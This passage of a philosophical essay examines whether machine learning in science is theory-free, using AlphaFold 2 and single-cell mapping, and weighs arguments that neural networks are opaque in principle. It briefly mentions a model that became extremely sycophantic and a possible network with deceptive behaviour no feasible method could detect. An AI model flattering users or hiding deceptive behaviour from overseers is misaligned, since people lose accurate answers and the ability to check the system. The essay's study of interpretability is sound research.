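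This proof depends on the theorems' uniformity assumption, which treats every way of filling in the gaps as equally likely. A world like that has no regularities to learn, and Andrews calls the assumption an inversion of Hume's idea that nature is uniform. Nobody believes it of real patients, since people with similar symptoms often have similar illnesses. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews (2024) concedes that the results hold "only in a very artificial setting". The theorems therefore show that a method can do better than a coin flip only if its assumptions suit the world it is used in. They don't show that learning from data is hopeless or that all methods are equally good in practice.

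A network's architecture can supply such an assumption without anybody noticing. The three examples above leave the output for (1, 1) open, so the choice of architecture can settle it. A formula without hidden units that fits the examples exactly has to be x1 + x2, which gives 2 for (1, 1). If we read any output above one half as a 1, this formula computes "or". A network with two hidden units could fit the same examples and compute exclusive or instead.

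However, this choice may not count as theory. Andrews counts the choice of a class of models as a theoretical assumption, and leaving out the hidden units is such a choice. But it draws on no knowledge of staircases, patients or anything else that the inputs might stand for. The no free lunch theorems show that learning needs some assumptions, but these could be very general, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The theorems don't show that learning needs assumptions about the subject matter, which is what the distinctness claim denies.

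Andrews' further arguments to fill this gap concern data. Scientists can't measure everything, so they must decide what to look at, at what magnification and how often. They must also decide whether a quantity comes in kinds, ranks or amounts. Physicists cool their instruments to reduce thermal noise because they know from theory that heat would contaminate the measurement. The resulting numbers have no built-in meaning, and a column of figures is about blood pressure only because people have connected it with blood pressure. A network's parameters capture patterns in the data, so in Andrews' view they represent something in the world only because the data do. Somebody also has to decide what the network should predict and what would count as success.

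The claim that machine learning is induction is less controversial, since a trained model uses old examples to classify new ones. Andrews mentions one dissenting paper, in which Buchholz and Raidl draw on Karl Popper's philosophy to argue that machine learning combines induction with deduction. Andrews replies that some induction remains even on Popper's view, which is enough for the argument.

A defender of the distinctness claim could still say that machine learning has shown the traditional account of induction to be wrong. Andrews acknowledges this option but rejects it on pragmatic grounds, citing how belief in theory-free learning affects scientific practice. The paper's two case studies therefore support the argument as well as illustrate it.

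### The theory-free ideal

The idea of theory-free learning is popular even though the argument against it is old. Some philosophers blame hype about artificial intelligence, but Andrews blames a conception of objectivity. Andrews thinks it reasonable that scientists should keep theory in its proper place, so that their methods don't assume what they are testing. But a more extreme view has grown up around this doctrine, which Andrews calls the theory-free ideal: that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input.

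The distinction comes from a debate about values. Philosophers such as Helen Longino and Heather Douglas have argued that science cannot be free of value judgements. How much evidence a regulator should demand before declaring a chemical safe, for example, depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. They also argue that denying this influence does harm, because it protects the values from criticism and makes them look objective. Andrews argues that science cannot be free of theory either, and that people who believe their method has no theoretical assumptions will not examine the ones it has.

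Andrews (2024) traces the ideal to Francis Bacon, who wanted investigators to gather facts with as few preconceptions as possible. It resurfaced among the founders of eugenics, including Francis Galton, who recommended collecting facts without any general principle that might prejudice the investigator. In work with the statistician Karl Pearson, Weldon praised methods that could reveal truths about nature "without introducing any theory". In Andrews' account, the ideal had little influence on most working scientists until the last fifty years, when general-purpose statistical methods had spread through the sciences, and it became prevalent only with big data and machine learning. Funding also contributes, since grants and sponsorship often depend on presenting one's methods as new and disruptive.

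Andrews accepts that some scientific uses of machine learning are new, in that the tools are easy to misuse and lack established standards. But Andrews argues that claims of distinctness turn possible misuse into an account of how the tools normally work, must work, or even should work. Suppose a researcher feeds hospital records to a network without asking how the hospital collected them. This is a mistake that another researcher could avoid. If philosophers report that ignoring the origin of data is simply how machine learning works, it no longer looks like a mistake.

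Andrews' philosophy of science is critical in that it examines both whether a description of science is true and how the description affects the people who accept it. Andrews counts philosophers among those who have spread a harmful description. Andrews' profile at the ACMI Lab, a machine-learning research group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the aim as "building philosophical accounts that encourage modellers towards epistemic rigour". In the paper's closing pages, Andrews also questions the common description of machine learning as the cause of automation and fragmentation in science, and suggests that machine learning may equally be a symptom of trends that began long before.

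Whether the theory-free ideal makes research worse is an empirical question, and it is harder to settle than whether induction needs assumptions. Andrews admits that the average scientist would probably deny that machine learning will soon make theory unnecessary. The evidence that the ideal nevertheless affects scientists' work comes mainly from the second of the paper's two cases, a method for mapping gene activity in cells. The other case, AlphaFold 2, shows machine learning at its most successful.

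### AlphaFold 2 and the uses of biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene fairly easily. Short stretches of the chain form regular coils and sheets because of repeated bonding along its backbone, and these are also manageable. The overall shape is much harder to predict, because it depends on side groups that attract or repel each other and water in many different ways. Andrews compares the problem to predicting how several kinds of spaghetti will settle in a pot when each kind has its own likes and dislikes.

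When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, they often change together over the course of evolution, even if they are far apart on the chain. Biologists can therefore find clues to a protein's shape by comparing related proteins from many species and looking for positions that vary together. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses these clues, and Andrews identifies four stages at which such knowledge enters the system.

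Background knowledge enters first through the data. DeepMind's team built a database by grouping protein sequences from existing collections. AlphaFold 2 lines up a new sequence with its evolutionary relatives, in what biologists call a multiple sequence alignment. It also uses the known structures of a few similar proteins as templates. From the alignment and templates it forms a "pair representation", which holds information about each pair of amino acids in the chain.

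The architecture also reflects the problem. The team treated protein folding as inferring a graph in space, with connections between amino acids that lie close together. The main part of the network refines the alignment and the pair representation in 48 successive blocks, using each to update the other. Another module turns the result into atom positions. The system then feeds the predicted structure back through the network and gives its final answer after three such rounds.

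The loss function is also specific to proteins. One term puts substantial weight on whether the amino acids face the right way. Another, added late in training, penalises structures that violate the known geometry of the bonds between amino acids, whereas a general-purpose loss would treat such violations like any other error.

Finally, scientists needed biology to tell whether the system worked. AlphaFold 2 became known for its success at CASP14, a contest in which predictions are judged against structures determined by experiment. Biologists could treat that success as evidence because they already had methods for finding protein structures and reasons to trust those methods.

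AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample to the idea that machine learning succeeds in science by ignoring what scientists know, but it is weaker evidence that theory is the reason for the success. To establish that, one would want to compare it with a system that had the same data and computing power but less biology in its design. Andrews also calls AlphaFold 2 "deeply theory-laden", which is in some tension with the paper's earlier claim that induction doesn't move along a scale from theory-driven to data-driven. If one model can be more deeply theory-laden than another, someone who thinks machine learning is distinct can still claim that it typically needs less theory than other methods, and the argument from induction doesn't count against that.

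### The maps that invented groups

Andrews' cautionary example comes from single-cell transcriptomics, the study of which genes are active in individual cells. A data set may cover thousands of genes in millions of cells. Each cell is then a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each gene. Nobody can picture such a space, so biologists follow a standard procedure to reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis first reduces it to a few dozen by finding the directions along which the data vary most. Then either t-SNE or UMAP produces a two-dimensional map that is meant to keep neighbouring cells together. Biologists colour the map and interpret its clusters as groups of cells with similar gene activity.

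A flat map of such data has to distort some distances. At most three points on a sheet of paper can all be equally far from one another, but in a space of thirty dimensions as many as thirty-one can. If thirty-one cells are all equally different from one another, any flat map will put some closer together than others, and a viewer may mistake these for a group.

With real cells, it is difficult to tell how serious the distortion is, because nobody knows the true arrangement. Andrews reports that in 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter therefore tested UMAP on a shape whose structure was already known. They could not recover that structure from the two-dimensional picture UMAP produced, and the picture contained groupings that did not exist in the original. Their other analyses showed that the standard sequence of steps fails to preserve distances, continuity, and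 both the local and the large-scale structure of the data. Researchers who relied on the maps had sometimes reached mistaken or conflicting conclusions.

Advocates of these maps had recommended them as data-driven and free of human bias. Chari and Pachter wrote that "there is little theoretical support for this practice". They recommended deciding in advance which features of the data matter and stating which measure of distance suits those features, rather than rejecting dimensionality reduction altogether. Andrews cites a similar case from neuroscience. Goddard and colleagues tested such methods on brain areas whose coding of visual features was already known, and found that the methods missed the most basic aspects of that coding.

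If Andrews is right that no use of machine learning is theory-free, the trouble with the maps can't have been a lack of theory. They too relied on assumptions, for instance that two dimensions are enough and that a particular kind of distance matters. But DeepMind's team chose its assumptions for AlphaFold 2 deliberately and could defend them with biology, while many users of the maps didn't think they were assuming anything. This contrast is a good argument for making assumptions explicit. The case is also relevant to the black box debate because hidden mechanisms didn't cause the failure. Anyone can look up how the methods work, and a fairly simple test exposed the problem. However, none of the three methods is a deep network, so the case can't show that problems with deep networks are equally easy to expose.

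### Can people build a model without knowing its subject?

Boge and Boon wrote before Andrews, but their positions suggest how they might respond. Boge already grants that deep learning begins with a conceptualisation of data, so he can accept everything Andrews says about measurement. He thinks deep learning lacks a conceptualisation of the thing the data are about. He follows the philosopher Henk de Regt in holding that a model explains something only if people have built it on a theory they find intelligible, and he calls deep-learning models "conceptually too poor" to help us understand underlying mechanisms. Andrews can point to AlphaFold 2, whose builders did have a conception of their target. Boge's description seems to fit a standard image classifier trained on brain scans better.

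Boon insists that people need concepts and judgement at every step of collecting and preparing data, yet she also holds that machine learning and "real science" operate in different domains, because we can learn nothing meaningful about the world from opaque data-models. Andrews (2024) finds this inconsistent, since if concepts shape the data, science that uses machine learning can't be free of them. Boon could answer that the concepts are in the work surrounding the machine, and that even carefully prepared data may produce a model containing nothing a person would recognise. That would defeat the objection, but she would still need a reason to think that we can learn nothing from an unrecognisable model.

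The most direct challenge to Andrews comes from *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, in which Termine, Ratti and Facchini agree that scientists need theory to use a machine-learning model but deny that anyone needs it to build one. By theory they mean "domain theory", the knowledge and concepts of the science in which people use the model, which excludes knowledge of statistics or learning algorithms.

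Their point of comparison is the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). With S, I and R as shares of the population, the standard equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which the disease spreads and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. Every symbol stands for something in an epidemic, and the equations include the product SI because a new infection requires a susceptible person to meet an infected one. Writing these equations required ideas about how diseases spread, and data only help to fix the values of β and γ.

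Building a neural network is different, according to Termine and colleagues. An engineer can use the same loss function to predict cancer risk from age as to predict income from financial risk. Training follows the slope of the loss whatever the data are about. The engineer must choose an architecture, but can do so based on the format of the data. Recurrent networks, for example, are a common choice for sequential data, whether brain signals or energy prices. Even choosing features, which once required an expert, is now often left to the network. Termine and colleagues call such steps "theory-indifferent", meaning that domain theory may inform them but need not.

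They illustrate this with an imaginary network called Netty. An engineer trains Netty to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain images and is then asked for a system that detects arthritis in knees. If the knee images have a similar format, the engineer can retrain Netty on them, perhaps adjusting a few settings, without learning anything about knees. Scientific models are usually harder to transfer to a new subject. Researchers have applied the SIR model to the spread of risk between financial firms, but first they had to assume that financial risk spreads much as a disease does, and only somebody who knows finance can judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

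An obvious objection is that somebody must have decided which knees were arthritic. Termine and colleagues accept that theory gets into a model through its data, and call this "theory-infection". But they regard data collection as separate from model-building, because different people usually do the two jobs and many models can share one data set. They agree that AlphaFold 2's design is full of biology, but consider it an exception. They also complain that Andrews alternates between saying that machine learning is necessarily theory-laden and saying that it ought to be.

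The two sides agree about most of the facts. Both find theory in the data and in the use of the results, but they disagree about whether preparing data is part of building a model, which is partly a question of words. Still, the Netty example shows a real difference between machine learning and most other modelling. Andrews accepts that machine learning changes where theory enters, and adds that computer simulation and statistics did so earlier. This seems right, but it leaves the two sides disputing how large the change is. Andrews has refuted the distinctness claim if it means that machine learning uses no theory, but the claim may well be true if it means that people can build an accurate network while knowing very little about its subject.

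When Termine and colleagues call a model accurate, they mean that its rate of correct predictions is high on data that resemble its training data. The climate network that could not handle warmer seas was accurate in this sense. Some machine-learning researchers argue that domain theory would make models more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Termine and colleagues leave that question open. They want philosophers to ask whether scientists should put theory into their models, rather than assume that it is always there.

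Machine learning might also produce theory. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) argue in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* that data can yield theoretically grounded models, contrary to an influential view that scientists cannot infer theories directly from data. If they are right, a network built with little domain theory could still help scientists find such theory.

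### From theory-freedom to opacity

Andrews' argument is about theory, and applying it to opacity extends it. *The Immortal Science of ML* does not argue separately that networks are transparent, and it does not describe claims of inscrutability as hyperbole. Andrews (2024) uses the phrase "hyperbolic declarations" for journalists' talk of revolutions in science.

The extension is natural because Andrews' opponents connect the two topics themselves. Srećković and colleagues describe machine learning as both uninterpretable and without theoretical foundations. Boge argues for a new kind of opacity partly on the grounds that deep learning lacks a prior conception of its target. If scientists do bring such a conception to their networks, as DeepMind's team did, that part of the argument fails for those networks. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, also extends Andrews' criticism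 of the distinctness claim, using it to help defend post-hoc explanations, which researchers construct after training to approximate a model's behaviour. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts, and is mainly interested in the phenomenon.

That distinction matters because a model can have theory in its inputs and still be one that nobody understands. ARC's network for finding the second largest of ten numbers is a clear example. Its builders chose the task, the architecture and the training data, and the subject matter, the order of numbers, is well understood. No theory was missing at any stage, but the researchers still could not explain most of the hidden units. The same could happen with a smaller network. Somebody might give it two hidden units for the exclusive-or task because one could count the inputs and the other could detect when both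 are on. Training could still produce the other network, in which neither unit does either job.

Termine and colleagues contrast deep networks with a simple regression of cancer risk on age, where the model is a line whose slope shows how much the risk increases with each year. A deep network has far too many dimensions for anyone to read it this way, and the features it constructs may mean nothing to experts in the field. AlphaFold 2 is somewhere in between. Its designers know that the pair representation as a whole concerns pairs of amino acids, because they designed it that way, but this doesn't tell them what each number in the table stands for after training.

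Andrews' argument therefore bears most directly on the world claim, that a model gives no understanding of the part of the world it predicts. Biologists can examine how a model trained on carefully prepared protein data is connected to proteins, whether or not they can read its parameters. The argument barely affects the meaning claim, that nobody knows what a model's internal quantities stand for. Andrews is right that a network's weights capture patterns in its training data, but somebody still has to find out which patterns.

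## Arguments that opacity cannot be removed, and replies

Today's large networks are hard to understand, but to show that they are opaque in principle, one needs a reason why no future work could help. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered five: networks are too big, their features match no human concept, they contain no compact mechanism, their training is too complex to anticipate, or finding the mechanism would take too much computation. Each argument's premises are numbered below. Some premises are empirical, so research could settle them, and others depend on what we mean by understanding.

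One way to test an argument that opacity cannot be removed is to ask whether it would also apply to brains, economies or climate models. Scientists understand each of these to some extent, so any argument that implies they can't is mistaken.

### Too many parameters

1. A large model has billions of parameters. (Empirical, and true.)
2. Nobody can know billions of separate numbers. (Empirical, and true.)
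3. Understanding a model requires knowing all of its parameters. (Depends on what counts as understanding.)
4. So nobody can understand a large model.

The premise about understanding is false of other large systems. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody knows the position and speed of each one. Yet physicists can explain why heating a sealed container of air from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles the pressure. The molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The explanation needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and volume, which summarize the molecular detail.

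Size can even make a system easier to understand. The share of heads in 100 coin tosses typically differs from one half by about five percentage points. In a million tosses, the typical difference is about 0.05 points, because the random differences between tosses cancel out. Random differences between molecules cancel out in the same way.

However, the weights in a network are not interchangeable like the molecules in a gas. Training gives each weight a particular value, and averaging them might leave out everything that matters. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* offers a closer comparison. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without knowing how the crystals in its steel vary from place to place, because the small scale affects the large scale only through a few quantities, such as heat and strain. Physicists call this scale separation. The essay suggests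 that networks might have it too, with simple operations such as associating names at a low level and representations of grammar or chess positions at a higher one. It presents this as a plausible story, not a prediction, and only research on real networks can show whether it is true.

Without the premise about understanding, the argument shows only the survey claim, that nobody can go through all the steps of the computation. This is plainly true of large models, but it is equally true of brains, which have tens of billions of neurons, and of economies, climate models and many older scientific tools. According to a March 2026 post on Crooked Timber, physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by making many random trials, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice.

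### Features that match no human concept

1. A network builds its own features during training, and nothing requires them to match human concepts. (Empirical, and true of ordinary training.)
2. Some of these features match no concept that people now have. (Empirical, and plausible.)
3. People could never acquire concepts that match them. (Partly empirical, and open.)
4. So nobody could ever know what these features stand for.

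Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, developed the idea of representational opacity to describe this problem. According to Ratti, they wrote that opaque representations have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts, and asked whether some of them are "permanently unknowable". In his later work, Humphreys added that a deep network's representations are implicit and distributed. They are implicit because somebody has to work out what they refer to, often without a known method, and distributed because many units help to represent each feature and each unit helps to represent many features. In most scientific models, by contrast, a single variable stands for a single thing, such as the share of a population that is infected.

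A distributed representation can still contain familiar concepts. Suppose one unit in a weather-prediction network holds temperature plus humidity, and another holds temperature minus humidity. A researcher who examines one unit at a time will find two odd mixtures, but half their sum is the temperature and half their difference is the humidity. With thousands of units, the right combination is much harder to find, but this is a practical difficulty.

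The more serious possibility is that no combination would give anything familiar. Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, argues that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. Her main example is recognizing handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like a vertical oval, whereas a deep network detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels, which it handles as tables of numbers. She says that people could not have come up with the network's features themselves. She also discusses AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without any human games. In her view, people can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and people and computers have none.

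But people can learn many ideas that they could not have come up with. Very few physicists could have invented relativity, but thousands of students learn it every year. Understanding a representation also does not seem to require shared experience. A bat locates a moth by the echoes of calls that are too high for people to hear. Nobody knows what this is like for the bat, but biologists know how the timing of an echo corresponds to distance. An echo that returns after six thousandths of a second comes from about a metre away. Similarly, a researcher could find out which property of an image a network's feature tracks, even though the researcher does not process images as the network does.

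The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. The Greeks still knew how the two were related, because they knew that the square drawn on the diagonal has exactly twice the area of the original. Fazi takes the term from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who applied it to successive scientific theories, and she notes that they didn't think it made comparison impossible. She also says only that adequate human representations of these procedures do not exist "at present". Her argument therefore supports the premise that some features match no concept people now have, but it doesn't show that people could never acquire a matching concept.

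It is hard to settle whether people could acquire such concepts. Finding a concept that matches a puzzling feature would show that the feature was not opaque in principle, but failing to find one, even for twenty years, would not show that none exists, because researchers may not have thought of it yet. Evidence that a feature had no short description would support Fazi's side better, but this is also hard to obtain.

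If the argument were sound, it would establish the meaning claim, that nobody knows what a model's internal quantities stand for. It could also support the world claim for a model that had picked up a real pattern in nature that people could not grasp. Unlike the argument from size, it does not apply to climate models, because their programmers named the variables. Nor does it apply to economies, at least not in the same way, since people generally know what a price or a wage is. It does apply to brains, because neuroscientists also have to work out what patterns of activity stand for, and being human does not let them read the patterns in their own brains.

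Ratti replies to Humphreys on different grounds. He accepts that opaque representations can prevent biologists from turning a model of cancer into an account of the mechanism. But if they only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. The opacity remains, but it is less of a problem for some purposes.

### No compact mechanism to find

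1. Large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. (Empirical, and widely accepted.)
2. Any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out many of the unusual cases that a network handles. (Empirical, and open.)
3. An explanation that leaves out these cases doesn't explain how the network works. (Depends on the purpose of the explanation.)
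4. So nobody can understand a large network by finding its mechanism.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue along these lines in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If this were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

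A simple count gives them some support. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different texts of that length. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so there are vastly more possible terabyte files than kilobyte texts, and almost none of those files can be described exactly in a kilobyte. But a trained network isn't a file picked at random, and an explanation doesn't have to reproduce every weight, since rescaling the weights can leave the output exactly the same, as in the XOR network.

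The size of a model's file also doesn't tell us the size of its procedure, because some of the file may be stored content. A telephone directory with a million entries won't fit into a paragraph, because the numbers follow no rule, but one sentence explains how it works: you find the name in alphabetical order and read the number next to it. A large language model has learned a great many facts, so part of its size may be content of this kind. Nobody knows how much, and recognising pedestrians is probably not like looking up a number.

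Limiting an explanation to a paragraph is also very demanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that an explanation should ideally fit into a person's short-term memory. No biologist can keep a full account of a cell in mind, but they still understand cells quite well, because they can look up one part at a time and rely on colleagues for the rest. An explanation of a network could fill a shelf of textbooks and still be useful. It might still miss rare cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the dangers often lie there. An engineer who must guarantee that a system is safe may therefore need more than a scientist who wants to know roughly how it works.

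Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's past failures. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another data set. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the parts they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activations down into a small number of active features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. These failures are a reason to expect slow progress, but they don't show that success is impossible. Researchers have also had successes, such as ARC's nearly complete account of a 32-parameter network.

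In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to the general claim that explanations of complex networks must become too complex to be useful. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't guarantee success. ARC's 432-parameter network is also closed, deterministic and man-made, and most of its units remain unexplained. Potts acknowledges that he still has no success story to point to in safety, and gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without finding any circuit responsible.

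Hendrycks and Hiscott think networks are readable at some level. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. If a pattern across thousands of neurons corresponds to honesty, researchers know something about what that pattern stands for. The argument would then establish the meaning claim for single neurons and small circuits, but not for the network as a whole.

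Their comparisons with other sciences support this narrower conclusion. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The argument applies to brains and economies as much as to networks, and in those cases scientists have responded by describing the system at a higher level.

### Training as a complex process

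Stein and Raidl also compare networks with complex systems, but they are concerned with how networks learn. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Small changes in how training starts, or in its data, can greatly change how it goes. (Empirical, with good evidence in some cases.)
2. These sensitivities, and the feedback between weights, are essential to how networks learn. (Partly empirical, since another training method might avoid them.)
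3. When a process has these properties, people struggle to anticipate its results without running it. (Empirical.)
4. So some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible.

Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which the choice of starting weights changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 per cent. In another, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for the eye to notice, and this reversed the trained network's classification of 16 out of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than by building interpretable systems from the start, may be "a pipe dream".

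They illustrate sensitivity with a formula that biologists use as a simple model of population growth. It takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself and then by 4, and repeats with the result. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. The rule is short and fully visible, but hardly anyone could guess the result without doing the arithmetic.

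The same formula shows why sensitivity doesn't rule out understanding. For almost any starting value, in the long run one third of the numbers fall below 0.25, and mathematicians can prove this without following any particular sequence. Stein and Raidl think a similar approach could help with networks. They suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which means ignoring some detail to find regularities. They mention the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall without describing individual hunts.

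Researchers have full access to the training process, but in Stein and Raidl's view they lack the ability to foresee its general course without running it and to steer it towards the result they want. Better theory can improve both abilities. For example, when a unit adds up more inputs, the sum tends to vary more, and over many layers the numbers can grow out of control. Engineers prevent this by making the starting weights smaller for units with more inputs. They still can't predict every run, but they understand this aspect of training better.

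At most, the argument shows that nobody can foresee the details of a training run. The four black box claims all concern the trained model, so this is not one of them. Nobody can predict in detail how a brain, an economy or the weather will develop, either. Climate scientists can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day in 2050, but they can explain why the planet will be warmer.

### Too hard to compute

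1. To understand a network, people must find the smallest part of it that produces the behaviour in question. (Depends on what counts as understanding.)
2. No fast method can find that part in every possible network. (Proved, on an assumption that most computer scientists accept.)
3. The networks that training produces are as difficult as the most difficult possible ones. (Empirical, and open.)
4. So nobody can understand large trained networks.

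The mathematical premise comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, though they don't conclude that understanding is impossible. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks of simple layered units like the XOR examples. Today's language models contain such networks. They define a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons together with the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are switched off. The whole network is always sufficient, so the interesting question is whether any circuit below a certain size is too.

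For a single input, a computer can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one is much harder. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. A clever method might avoid most of these tests, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) for any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

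The problem is harder still if a circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. In Adolfi and colleagues' view, this partly explains why some circuits look right on the examples researchers test but fail on others. They also proved that the difficulty generally remains when the network has few layers, when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, or when the method only has to be very likely to succeed.

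These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every network, including those built to be as difficult as possible. Mathematicians typically prove such results by translating a problem already known to be hard into a network, so that finding a small circuit would solve the original problem. The proofs don't show how often training produces such networks.

Many problems that people solve every day are hard in the worst case. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a long logical formula true, is NP-complete, but programs for it work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using techniques from these programs to find circuits for single inputs. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes a similar point about cryptography. It accepts that somebody could build a small network with deceptive behaviour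 that no feasible method would detect, so some possible networks are opaque in principle, or close to it. But it argues that training produces a special class of networks, which are unlikely to be so difficult.

Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful. They agree that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give conflicting results or circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. This is some evidence that the problem is hard for real networks, but the methods could also fail because they are poor or because the networks don't contain small circuits. Researchers could test this by training many networks of different sizes on tasks with known solutions and measuring how quickly the search gets harder as the networks grow.

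The premise that people need the smallest circuit is easier to reject. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show with a toy network that there are several weaker standards. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Six parts compute values from them, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the parts have the value 1:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
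| A | x2 |
| B | x1 |
| C | x1 |
| D | x1 XOR x2 |
| E | x1 XOR x2 |
| F | always 0 |

The output is always equal to x2, because B and C cancel each other out, D and E do the same, and F contributes nothing. This allows circuits of four kinds:

- The whole network is *quasi-minimal*: it contains at least one part, such as A, that it can't do without, but it may also contain useless parts, such as F.
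- A, B and C together are *locally minimal*: removing any one of them changes the output, although removing both B and C doesn't.
- B and D together are *subset-minimal*: nothing smaller within this pair gives the right output.
- A alone is *cardinally minimal*: no smaller circuit in the network works.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input. It can put the neurons in order and switch off the first half, then switch off more if the output stays the same or switch some back on if it changes. By halving the range each time, it finds a neuron whose removal changes the output, which takes about twenty tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many useless neurons, which limits how much it explains. Finding a locally minimal circuit takes more tests, up to roughly the square of the number of neurons. That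 circuit may not be the smallest, but it may still be understandable, as a proof can be when a shorter one exists.

Researchers are also making progress on actual networks. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in image-recognition models and proved that they stay close to the full model's output over whole ranges of inputs, not just on tested examples. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. Mathematicians count that as fast, but it doesn't contradict the hardness results, which concern methods that reliably find the smallest circuit, or one close to it, in every possible network.

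Even if all its premises were true, this argument would not fully establish the meaning claim, because a researcher could find the smallest circuit without knowing what its neurons stand for, or know what some neurons stand for without finding the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that a computer can quickly solve one problem about meaning. Given one set of inputs that show a certain thing and another set that don't, it can find every neuron that responds strongly to all of the first set and none of the second. The researcher has to supply the concept, so this method doesn't help with features that match no concept she has.

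The theorems don't cover economies or climate models, and nobody has to search for a climate model's equations, because its programmers wrote them. But similar results hold for brains. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that the task of understanding a cognitive system through its circuits is hard even to approximate. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, studied a simple model of biological neurons that are either on or off. They proved that working out whether a signal will ever reach the output neuron belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP-complete problems. The difficulty comes from loops, which allow a neuron's state to depend on its own earlier state. A multi-layer perceptron has no loops, so finding its output is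 easy. On this measure, brains are harder to understand than such networks. Neuroscientists have nevertheless found some of the brain's circuits. Sharma and Srivastava mention the discovery that suppressing a single pair of neurons in a fruit fly eliminates certain feeding behaviours.

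## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Theorems about the hardest possible networks don't establish how hard it is to understand the networks that people actually train. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this question by trying to work out which parts of a trained network produce its output, and how. They have explained a few small networks almost completely. In large language models, they have explained particular answers, usually in part.

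### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known small example is a network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it on addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Clocks add hours modulo 12 in the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type behind today's language models, with more than 200,000 parameters. It saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums during training. Each number had its own input, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

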